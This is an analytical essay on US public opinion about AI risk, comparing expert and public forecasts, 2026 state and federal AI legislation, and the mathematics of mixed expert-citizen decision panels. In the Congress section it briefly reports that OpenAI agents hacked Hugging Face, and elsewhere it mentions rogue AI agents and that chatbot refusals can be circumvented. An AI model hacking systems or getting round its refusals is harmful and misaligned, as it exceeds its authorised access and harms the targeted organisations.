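| Say how likely AI is to cause extinction | US voters, 2026 | 27% thought it likely |
| Say how concerned they are that AI "could potentially" threaten survival | US adults, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

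An open question counts only the people who think of a concern themselves, while a direct question also counts those who would never have raised it but agree that it sounds bad. The phrase "could potentially" also makes it easy to agree, since someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% can truthfully say that it concerns her. The surveys also cover different populations and dates, and Quinnipiac's came soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents, so the wording doesn't explain the whole gap.

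Poll results also depend on the answer options. When Rethink Priorities asked roughly 5,600 US adults in early 2025 how much they worried about AI's possible effects, most said only a little or not at all. A large majority could still be "concerned", because people can have an opinion about a danger without spending much time worrying about it.

Pollsters also get different answers about halting AI. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development. 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on 2,051 adults interviewed in the same month, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. These results can both be right, because halting the most powerful systems pending safety checks would leave today's chatbots running, while a complete stop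 might not.

Voters' priorities are even easier to misread. In May 2026, 77% of the 1,002 registered voters surveyed for Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Four months later, AI came last among the issues ranked in the Bores poll. Only the Bores poll measured how much AI mattered to people compared with other issues, so it is more useful to a politician deciding which bill to spend a year on.

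Some advocates of talking about everyday harms say that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and they treat this as a sign that warnings about extinction don't work. They credit the figures to a Seismic Foundation report, but *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), Seismic's announcement of that report, lists the main findings without any such fall. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the full report among their evidence that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%. Seismic did its fieldwork only in June 2025, so the earlier figure would have to come from another survey, which may have asked a different question.

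Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't refute the 36% either, because losing control of AI is a different event from AI threatening human survival, and Seismic polled five countries 15 months earlier. Pollsters also choose which answers to add together. If Quinnipiac had counted only people who were "very" concerned, its figure would have been 38%. Comparing one pollster's combined figure with another's "very concerned" figure could make worry appear to have halved when nobody had changed their mind. It is unclear whether a similar mismatch produced the reported fall from 67% to 36%. Without the wording of both questions, that fall is poor evidence that talk of extinction puts people off.

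### Where experts and the public part

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the US public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) compared the two groups, using an August 2024 survey of 5,410 US adults and a separate survey of experts. WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts* reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. More than three-quarters of the experts, but only 24% of the public, thought AI would benefit them personally.

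The experts disagreed among themselves almost as much. Among the men, 63% expected a positive effect, but only 36% of the women did. Since they all work in the field, knowledge of machine learning can't easily explain this 27-point gap. Calling an effect positive also involves both a prediction and a preference. Two experts can agree that AI will make medicines cheaper and leave illustrators without work, and still disagree about whether the country will be better off.

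Large majorities of both experts and the public worried about AI giving people inaccurate information, and both groups doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively. But experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, while the public saw a greater threat to teachers, musicians and doctors. These predictions can eventually be tested against employment figures.

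Anthropic asked more of these testable questions in *The AI Expectations Gap*, a study published in October 2026. Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for it in August, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered an internal poll. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while US workers said 28% of theirs.

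Anthropic's staff and the public mostly agreed about what AI can do now, but differed widely on how quickly it would improve. Roughly a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, conduct and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Nine in ten employees expected AI to manage this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, 19–40% of the public thought AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

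Using AI accounts for part of the gap. Among Americans who regularly used it at work, 56% thought it would be able to do at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, twice the share among people who had never tried it. At Anthropic the figure was 96%. Its employees see models before the public does and have bigger budgets for using them. They also chose to join a company founded on the expectation of rapid progress, and the company is worth more if investors share that expectation. The 91% figure may turn out to be right, but the 1,334 opinions behind it are not independent.

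The public can also change its mind quickly. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults about the Nobel-level discovery again in September, the share expecting one had risen from 39% to 44%. Purely random samples of that size would rarely differ by more than about 1.5 points by chance. Weighting widens that range somewhat, but the rise is probably real.

### Forecasts that have come due

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with a record of predicting world events unusually well, were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies came closest and were slightly too optimistic.

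Some forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but still predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September.

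This record is evidence against the idea that good general forecasters can stand in for people who know AI, and against the idea that the public has better instincts than specialists about the pace of progress. It also weakens a common argument for ignoring company leaders, which is that they exaggerate to attract investment. They did exaggerate a little, but a policymaker who discounted everything they said would have made a bigger mistake in the other direction.

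The ranking is less secure than it looks because the outcomes of its many questions are related. Revenue and test scores rose together because AI improved quickly, so anyone who expected rapid progress would do well on nearly every question. Eighteen months of AI forecasts are therefore more like one trial than dozens of separate ones. If progress stalls in 2027, the cautious forecasters may rank higher.

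A short forecasting record can mislead. The usual scoring rule squares the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives a breakthrough a 10% chance and a bold one gives it 40%. The cautious forecaster scores 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, while the bold one scores 0.36 or 0.16. After a single breakthrough, the bold forecaster looks far wiser, even though the cautious one would score better over many such forecasts if fewer than a quarter of the events happened.

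Company leaders also knew what their unreleased models could do, and they could help a revenue forecast come true by launching a product. These advantages don't make them good judges of other subjects, such as how a chatbot will affect a lonely teenager. Their record is a reason to question them closely, as witnesses, about what is coming.

Longer-term forecasts are still far apart. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming it happens this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). This time, the superforecasters expected it slightly sooner than the experts did.

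Those dates may conflict less with the expectations of Anthropic's staff than they seem to, because the milestones differ. One discovery could be enough for the Nobel question, but the panel's milestone requires AI to pass in every occupation. If AI had an independent 98% chance of passing in each of 50 occupations, it would pass in all of them only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). The chances are in fact linked, so the true figure would be higher. The panel also answered before the summer of 2026, and many of its members may have since brought their dates forward.

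Forecasting records are weakest as evidence on the most important question, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe this decade at 1% and another at 10%, and the decade passes safely. Their Brier scores on that question would be 0.0001 and 0.01, and one ordinary question about revenue could outweigh the difference. If the catastrophe does happen, there may be no survivors to compare the forecasts. Accurate forecasts about FrontierMath are some evidence that a person understands the speed of progress, which bears on the danger, but they don't test that person's estimate of how a very capable system would behave.

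### Accuracy and acceptable risk

Americans wanted AI to slow down while underestimating how quickly it was improving, so better forecasts might well make them more worried. This doesn't fit the usual complaint about mass alarm, which is that people overestimate what they fear. In Anthropic's study, members of the public and staff who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The staff were more alarmed about jobs than the public. Most employees expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most workers expected it to stay at or below about 8%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. These findings don't vindicate every popular fear, because someone who underestimates AI's abilities can still be wrong about how much water a data centre uses.

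Suppose the staff turn out to be right about both unemployment and growth. Their median answers implied that the US economy would be growing by 17.1% a year in 2030, while the public's implied 5.4%. At 17.1%, the economy would double in about four and a half years. Unemployment would rise from 4.2% to 12%, putting roughly 13 million more Americans out of work. An engineer with shares in an AI company and a bookkeeper with a mortgage could accept all these forecasts and still disagree about whether to go ahead. The engineer's better forecasting record wouldn't give her the authority to decide how much the bookkeeper should be asked to lose.

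Brookings similarly argues that studying public attitudes lets policymakers write rules that reflect public values as well as technical or commercial needs. But polls are a crude way to learn those values. Most Americans in the September CBS News survey wanted to slow AI down, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A government can't easily do both, and pollsters don't make respondents choose. Public consultations give people more room to explain their views, and an assembly could ask its members to weigh the trade-off directly, though they might then change their minds.

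Americans also have no obvious candidate to make the choice for them. Only 24% told Quinnipiac that they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, the group with the best record in Todd's scoring. They may reasonably believe that a chief executive knows what the next model will do but doubt that he will put their interests first. They trust politicians little more. In May 2026, CBS News found that two-thirds of adults doubted government policy would make sure people used AI appropriately, and 39% told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on the issue. Independent safety standards were far more popular. 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet them even if that slowed development, though someone would still have to decide how strict to make them.

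## Whether public alarm crowds out expertise and other concerns

Independent safety standards would give specialists more work, so public demand for them doesn't seem to threaten expertise. But critics of mass alarm are thinking of cases where millions of people take fright at once and politicians have to respond within weeks. In those cases, they expect louder or more popular concerns to crowd out expert advice or other concerns.

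People who say that public alarm crowds out expertise and other concerns may be making any of four claims. Fear of one harm from AI may leave people less worried about another. Legislators may pass popular measures in place of technical ones. Experts may lose credibility, or access to officials, when politicians dismiss the whole debate as hysteria. Alarm may also turn into violence and threats that frighten people out of public life. These claims need different kinds of evidence. An experiment can test whether one fear displaces another, but not what a legislature would have passed if the public had been less alarmed.

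### Extinction and present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a *Washington Post* article called the danger "purely hypothetical". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract from the harm AI is already doing. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

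In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

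Participants then rated the risks in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing a harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The extinction headlines raised fear of extinction. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

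| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce three or four apparent effects by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). The p-values in the table are therefore adjusted to set a stricter standard.

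Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 looks like distraction, and it narrowly misses the adjusted threshold. Study 3, a larger study with 4,800 participants, found no such fall. Its estimate of +0.11 had an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as Study 2 suggested is unlikely. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

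These results come from paid survey participants who answered questions straight after reading a few headlines. Months of frightening news might affect people differently. A rating scale also lets people worry a great deal about everything, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislative committees have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

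Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, describes the near-total collapse in American states that year of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment by automated systems. Critics of extinction talk had wanted people to concentrate on this sort of present harm. Legislators turned mostly to child safety, data centres and consumer protection, which also concern present harms, rather than to extinction. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, passed in 2024 and later cut back heavily, had also been in trouble from the start. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) notes that Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations on the day he signed it because he feared it would hamper innovation.

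### What legislatures passed

Leicht's prediction that easier causes would take over AI safety seems to fit the state laws of 2026. By Brennen's count, 14 states enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar systems in the first half of the year, compared with two in all of 2025. Republicans fully controlled eight of those states and Democrats six.

States also passed 28 laws on data centres by 1 July, only one more than by the same date in 2025, but their content had changed. For 15 years these laws had done little except grant tax breaks. Now Oklahoma required electricity companies to make large users pay the costs of serving them, and Idaho limited where data centres could buy cooling water. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on construction, but the governor vetoed it.

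Far fewer states have laws on the most advanced models. Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois. Illinois joined the other two in 2026 and became the first state to require independent safety audits of these models. California's vetoed SB 1047 had included the same requirement.

The chatbot laws may have taken time from other AI bills. States enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Excluding chatbot laws, the total fell from at least 119 to 95, or by about a fifth. A drop like this would be expected if legislatures can pass only so many AI laws a year and take up popular subjects first.

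But President Trump's order of December 2025 is another possible explanation. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It also said the federal government should leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and data centres. Cautious state legislators therefore had a reason to regulate chatbots rather than frontier models, whatever voters wanted. Brennen thinks the order may have influenced what the new laws covered and how many states passed any, which fell from 39 to 29 by midyear.

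Popular measures can also help technical ones pass. Connecticut put chatbot safeguards and parental controls into a 74-page law that also protects whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped that laws prompted by everyday harms would help technical measures pass in this way. In July, California legislators were considering a bill that would require companies to assess the risks of companion chatbots before releasing them.

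A bigger problem with the chatbot laws may be who writes them. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes how Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after using Character.AI chatbots, went to state lawmakers to help design protections for children. But the technology industry has had a large part in drafting many of the bills, and some that became law in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots.

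Culpepper's rule that business loses power when the public is paying attention needs qualifying here. Public pressure put chatbots on the agenda, and voters noticed whether their state had passed a chatbot law. But few would have read the law's definition of a chatbot, and companies then influenced details like this that hardly anyone was watching. Independent specialists could have caught the exemptions, so in this case more expertise was needed alongside public concern.

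Legislators can revisit a weak law while the public still cares. New York's first AI companion law, in force since November 2025, covered systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship. In October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed another, which applies to AI systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses" to users. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* counts 12 categories of features that companies may not offer to minors. The month before, California Governor Newsom signed 13 child-protection bills. They include parental controls for chatbots and a ban on toys with AI companions, according to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

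### Where the bills in Congress stand

Congress has also moved faster on popular subjects. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care that senators consider essential. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals that targeted addictive design and chatbots, among other things. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the full Senate voted 73–25 to take up an energy and permitting bill that would protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The vote opened the bill to amendment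 but did not pass it.

Senate talks on catastrophic risk have not reached a committee vote. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In late September, both told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said the two parties didn't yet agree on the text, so a vote would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress. In November, he instead hoped for common ground in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

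The main House bill on advanced models is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. It would require companies to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. It began as part of a 269-page draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who split the draft into 11 bills so that fewer committees would have to consider each one. As of September, none of the 11 had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. By the end of that month, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

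The dispute over state laws contributes a lot to the delay, and the president's opposition makes any safety law harder to pass. Neither obstacle has much to do with legislators spending their time on data centres or chatbots. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) reports that several bills are circulating in Congress, with no clear agreement on what a final law should include.

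Alarm also helped produce some of these bills. In July, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two House members cited the incident when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency work out how to detect and control AI agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists that technical bill alongside a blunter proposal from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently. The two proposals reached Congress within a week of each other.

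Nat Purser, who works on US policy for an institute that wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because the public had become more engaged. She has an interest in sounding hopeful, and it will be difficult to find enough votes. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes, and Democrats have at least 259 in the House. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gives children's safety and limits on chip exports the best chance of becoming law.

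### The moratorium vote and the "hoax"

Both sides cite the Senate's 99–1 vote of July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht attributes the result to opposition that senators believed was genuine, while people who want a movement see the vote as evidence that public opposition can defeat a rich industry.

The vote is poor evidence for either view. Since 99 senators voted the same way, the count doesn't show which of them feared their constituents, listened to specialists, or wanted to protect their own states' powers. Senators who mildly supported the moratorium also had little reason to defend it publicly once it was certain to lose.

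The vote's consequences are more informative. States remained free to pass technical laws as well as popular ones, and California adopted SB 53 less than three months later. In *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) describe how both Newsom and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected when Trump returned to the subject with his December order. In this case, broad opposition to federal interference protected the specialists' work.

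Trump's attacks on public fears in September 2026 are better evidence that experts can lose credibility. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports that, before this, a former Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction had gone viral and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. Trump was therefore dismissing insiders along with the public, and he accused Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

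David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, made the more substantial argument that the companies wanted to slow down partly because they could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. That suspicion is based on the companies' commercial interests, so Sacks could have raised it even if no voter had worried about AI. The White House had also abandoned the Biden administration's safety rules in January 2025, well before the public alarm of 2026.

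Accusations of foreign influence have hurt experts by association. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum claimed in May 2026 that "foreign-sourced dark money" was behind some opposition to data centres. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned data centre in Utah, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers were working for China. He later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026).

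A small Chinese operation did use ChatGPT to write posts against data centres under fake American identities. OpenAI banned the accounts, which were probably run by a private Chinese company. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such threats, said the debate already existed and that he saw no sign the operation had influenced it. KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports this alongside a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, a majority too large for a few fake accounts to explain.

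House Republicans nevertheless asked the FBI to investigate. One of the reports they relied on noted that campaigns in Virginia, Wisconsin and Georgia used similar language about water, energy and bills. But people facing the same kind of construction in their towns would likely raise the same problems. Another report treated a panel at the Capitol on "the existential threat of AI" as key evidence because two of the speakers were Chinese academics. TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* names them as Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Researchers who discuss extinction with Chinese colleagues may have no view on electricity bills in Virginia, yet an unrelated local dispute made their meeting look suspicious. Opponents of both groups made that connection, not the public.

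It is harder to show that experts lost access. The National reports that on 29 September, five weeks before the election, Trump dismissed calls for more regulation and then had lunch with dozens of technology executives. Developers thus kept their access at the height of the alarm. In Congress, the alarm increased demand for independent specialists. The FRONTIER Act would license outside organisations to assess companies. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate commerce committee, has proposed independent audits before release and enforceable standards written by a federal technical agency. If Congress adopts either plan, specialists will have legal powers that they lacked when AI drew less public attention.

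### Violence and threats

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about existential risk that year and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public discussion server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence and intimidation.

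His writings suggest that fear of extinction played a part, but they don't establish why he acted. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people for shooting at the same house and then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection with the first suspect, so the shooting is weak evidence about fear of AI unless a motive emerges.

Very few frightened people become violent. Quinnipiac's September poll suggests that 38% of the roughly 260 million American adults, or about 100 million people, are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Transformer adds that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because many people who fear AI think they have much less time.

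Violence could crowd people out even if it is rare, since one petrol bomb can frighten executives who hear about it. People in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, but many people on social media celebrated it. Transformer compares the celebration to the reaction after UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson, was killed in December 2024, which suggests some of the hostility was towards rich executives in general. To show that violence crowds people out, researchers would have to find officials or specialists who stopped speaking, changed their advice or left their posts out of fear.

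People who raise concerns about AI face intimidation too. Trump ended one of his September posts with "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" The post is far less serious than a petrol bomb, but an engineer deciding whether to reveal a hidden test result might reasonably take a president's warning seriously. Members of Congress have also asked the FBI to look into data centre opponents, so someone planning to speak at a county hearing might reasonably take the warning seriously as well.

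### Which claims hold up

The evidence best supports the claim that popular measures advance faster than technical ones. States and Congress both moved faster on chatbots and data centres than on advanced models, and states passed fewer AI laws of other kinds. But federal pressure on the states and disagreement in Congress explain at least part of that, and alarm also led to technical bills that might not otherwise exist. Experiments count against the claim that fear of extinction displaces concern about present harms, though nobody has tested it as rigorously on funders or legislatures. Experts have lost some credibility by association with the public, mainly because opponents of regulation attacked both together. Violence did occur, but there is no good evidence so far that it has driven anyone out of AI policy.

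## Whether a mixed group decides better than experts alone

Citizens who vote alongside experts could make AI policy decisions worse, even if public alarm hasn't driven the experts out. Advocates of citizens' assemblies expect citizens to improve decisions, and often cite mathematical results as support. These results apply only to questions with a right answer, so they can't settle how much danger a society should accept.

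### When majorities are right

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than one person's judgement. His jury theorem covers a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It applies when every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right and the voters are independent, meaning that learning that one is right gives no clue about the others. Under these conditions, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

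The theorem works in reverse when each member is right less than half the time. If each is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 members is right only about 16% of the time. People's accuracy can easily fall below half when the obvious answer is wrong. For example, most people who watch a chatbot refuse a dangerous request in a demonstration may conclude that it is safe, while a specialist would know several ways to get round the refusal.

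Condorcet's theorem assumes that all voters are equally likely to be right, which isn't true of a panel of specialists and citizens. Take three specialists who are each right 80% of the time. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Adding two citizens who are each right 60% of the time lowers that to 86.9%, because the citizens turn a correct majority into a wrong one more often than the reverse. Adding 98 such citizens instead raises it to more than 98%. If everyone judges independently, then, adding a couple of citizens is worse than adding none, but adding a large number is better than either.

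Giving specialists' votes more weight would avoid the dip. The best weights are proportional to the logarithm of each voter's odds of being right, which here makes one specialist's vote worth about 3.4 citizens' votes (ln 4 ÷ ln 1.5). But setting the weights requires knowing how likely each member is to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns that signs of competence, such as a university education, can mislead. It also describes the philosopher David Estlund's argument that people could rightly object to being ruled by others whose greater competence nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt. Specialists disagree about the largest risks from AI, and events have not yet shown who is right, so the weights would be guesswork.

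Members of real groups often don't judge independently. Secret ballots don't guarantee independence, because people who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading article. Suppose the 101 members who are each right 60% of the time all copy one source on half of the questions, and that source is also right 60% of the time. The majority's accuracy falls from about 98% to about 79% (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98), so one expert who is right 80% of the time would be slightly more accurate.

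Copying does even more damage if members do it separately. In one model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each member copies an opinion leader with some probability. In an example where that probability is one half, the leader and the members who don't copy are each right 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong, about half of the others copy the mistake and 40% of the rest make it themselves. Only about 30% of the votes are then correct, so the majority is wrong too. The group is right about 60% of the time, no better than a single member. In a very large group, the leader's opinion decides the result once each member's chance of copying exceeds one in six, since (1 − 1/6) × 0.6 = 0.5.

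Members of a citizens' assembly all hear the same briefing, so they share a source. In a later version of the theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, majority decisions still become more accurate as the group grows, but only up to a ceiling, which is roughly the share of cases in which the shared evidence points people the right way. If one briefing in five misleads most of those who hear it, an assembly of a million would still be right only about 80% of the time. Once an assembly is fairly large, the choice of speakers therefore matters more than the number of seats.

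Organisers can reduce the problem by inviting specialists who disagree and asking members to write down their own judgement before they talk. Members still need to talk because discussion gives each of them information that only others had, but it also leaves them relying on the same information. Specialists face this trade-off too, and ten evaluators who trained in the same few laboratories may provide far fewer than ten independent judgements.

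### Averaging guesses

When the answer is a number, a group can average its members' guesses. The benefit of doing so follows an exact rule:

Group's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity of guesses

Diversity here is the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average. Suppose three people guess 10, 20 and 60 when the truth is 40. Their squared errors are 900, 400 and 400, which average 566.7. The group's average guess is 30, and the squared distances from it are 400, 100 and 900, which average 466.7. Subtracting this diversity from the average squared error leaves 100, which is the squared error of the group's average guess.

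The group does better than all three of its members. Since diversity can't be negative, a group's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. But an expert who guesses 38 has a squared error of only 4. If the expert joins the group, the group's average guess becomes 32 and its squared error 64. The expert improves the group's guess, but anyone who could ask the expert alone would get a more accurate one.

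Changing a guess to make a group more diverse generally changes the average individual error as well, so Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, calls it a basic mathematical mistake to conclude that more diversity means less error. If the person who guessed 10 had guessed 0, diversity would have risen from 466.7 to 622.2, but the group's squared error would also have risen, from 100 to about 178.

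A newcomer helps a group's average most by erring in the opposite direction from everyone else. If the true value is 40 and three specialists who learned from the same textbook all guess 50, their average has a squared error of 100. A citizen who guesses 10 is further from the truth than any of them, but brings the average to exactly 40. A guess of 80 would instead raise the average to 57.5 and the squared error to about 306.

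In Todd's scoring of AI forecasts, experts underestimated progress and the public underestimated it even more, so averaging their forecasts would have been less accurate than using the experts' alone. Averaging the experts' forecasts with those of company leaders, who slightly overestimated progress, would probably have helped. Specialists and nurses might well err in opposite directions about how an AI system will affect a hospital ward, but Todd's scoring doesn't cover such questions.

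The kind of task matters too. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated quantities, while ability tended to matter more on hard technical or mathematical problems. When groups chose between options, as policy forums mostly do, it was often unclear which mattered more.

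### Whether diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) makes the boldest mathematical claim for mixed groups. It found that a team picked at random from a varied pool of intelligent problem-solvers could beat a team of the pool's best individuals.

Their problem-solvers were simple search procedures on a computer. Each of 2,000 points on a circle has a value, and the procedures search for the highest. Each procedure has three different step lengths between 1 and 20. It tries them in turn, moves whenever one leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. There are 6,840 possible procedures (20 × 19 × 18). In a team, each member continues from where another stopped. A team of ten random procedures did better than a team of the ten that had performed best alone.

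Hong and Page's explanation was that the best performers in a large pool resemble one another, so they get stuck in the same places. In *Making the Difference*, Page applied the idea to companies, arguing that people with different tools can achieve more by combining them than by using them separately.

They also proved a theorem that rests on four assumptions: no procedure ever makes an answer worse, each one sometimes fails to find the best answer, some procedure can move from any answer short of the best to a different one, and a single procedure has the best average performance. Under these assumptions, a large enough random team will beat an equally large team of the best performers from a much bigger random draw.

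Hélène Landemore, who proposed the three-tier global consultation on AI, made this result central to her case for democracy. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) reasons that including more people brings in more ways of seeing a problem, so inclusive groups should make better decisions. She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one dissenting juror starts a discussion that leads the jury to a verdict none of its members could have justified alone. She accepts that widely shared prejudices would make a majority's decisions worse, but thinks a free society with reasonably informed voters is unlikely to have both large errors and little diversity.

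The film shows well how discussion can bring out what individuals have missed. It is weaker evidence that dissenters improve decisions, because the screenwriter decided that its dissenter would be right.

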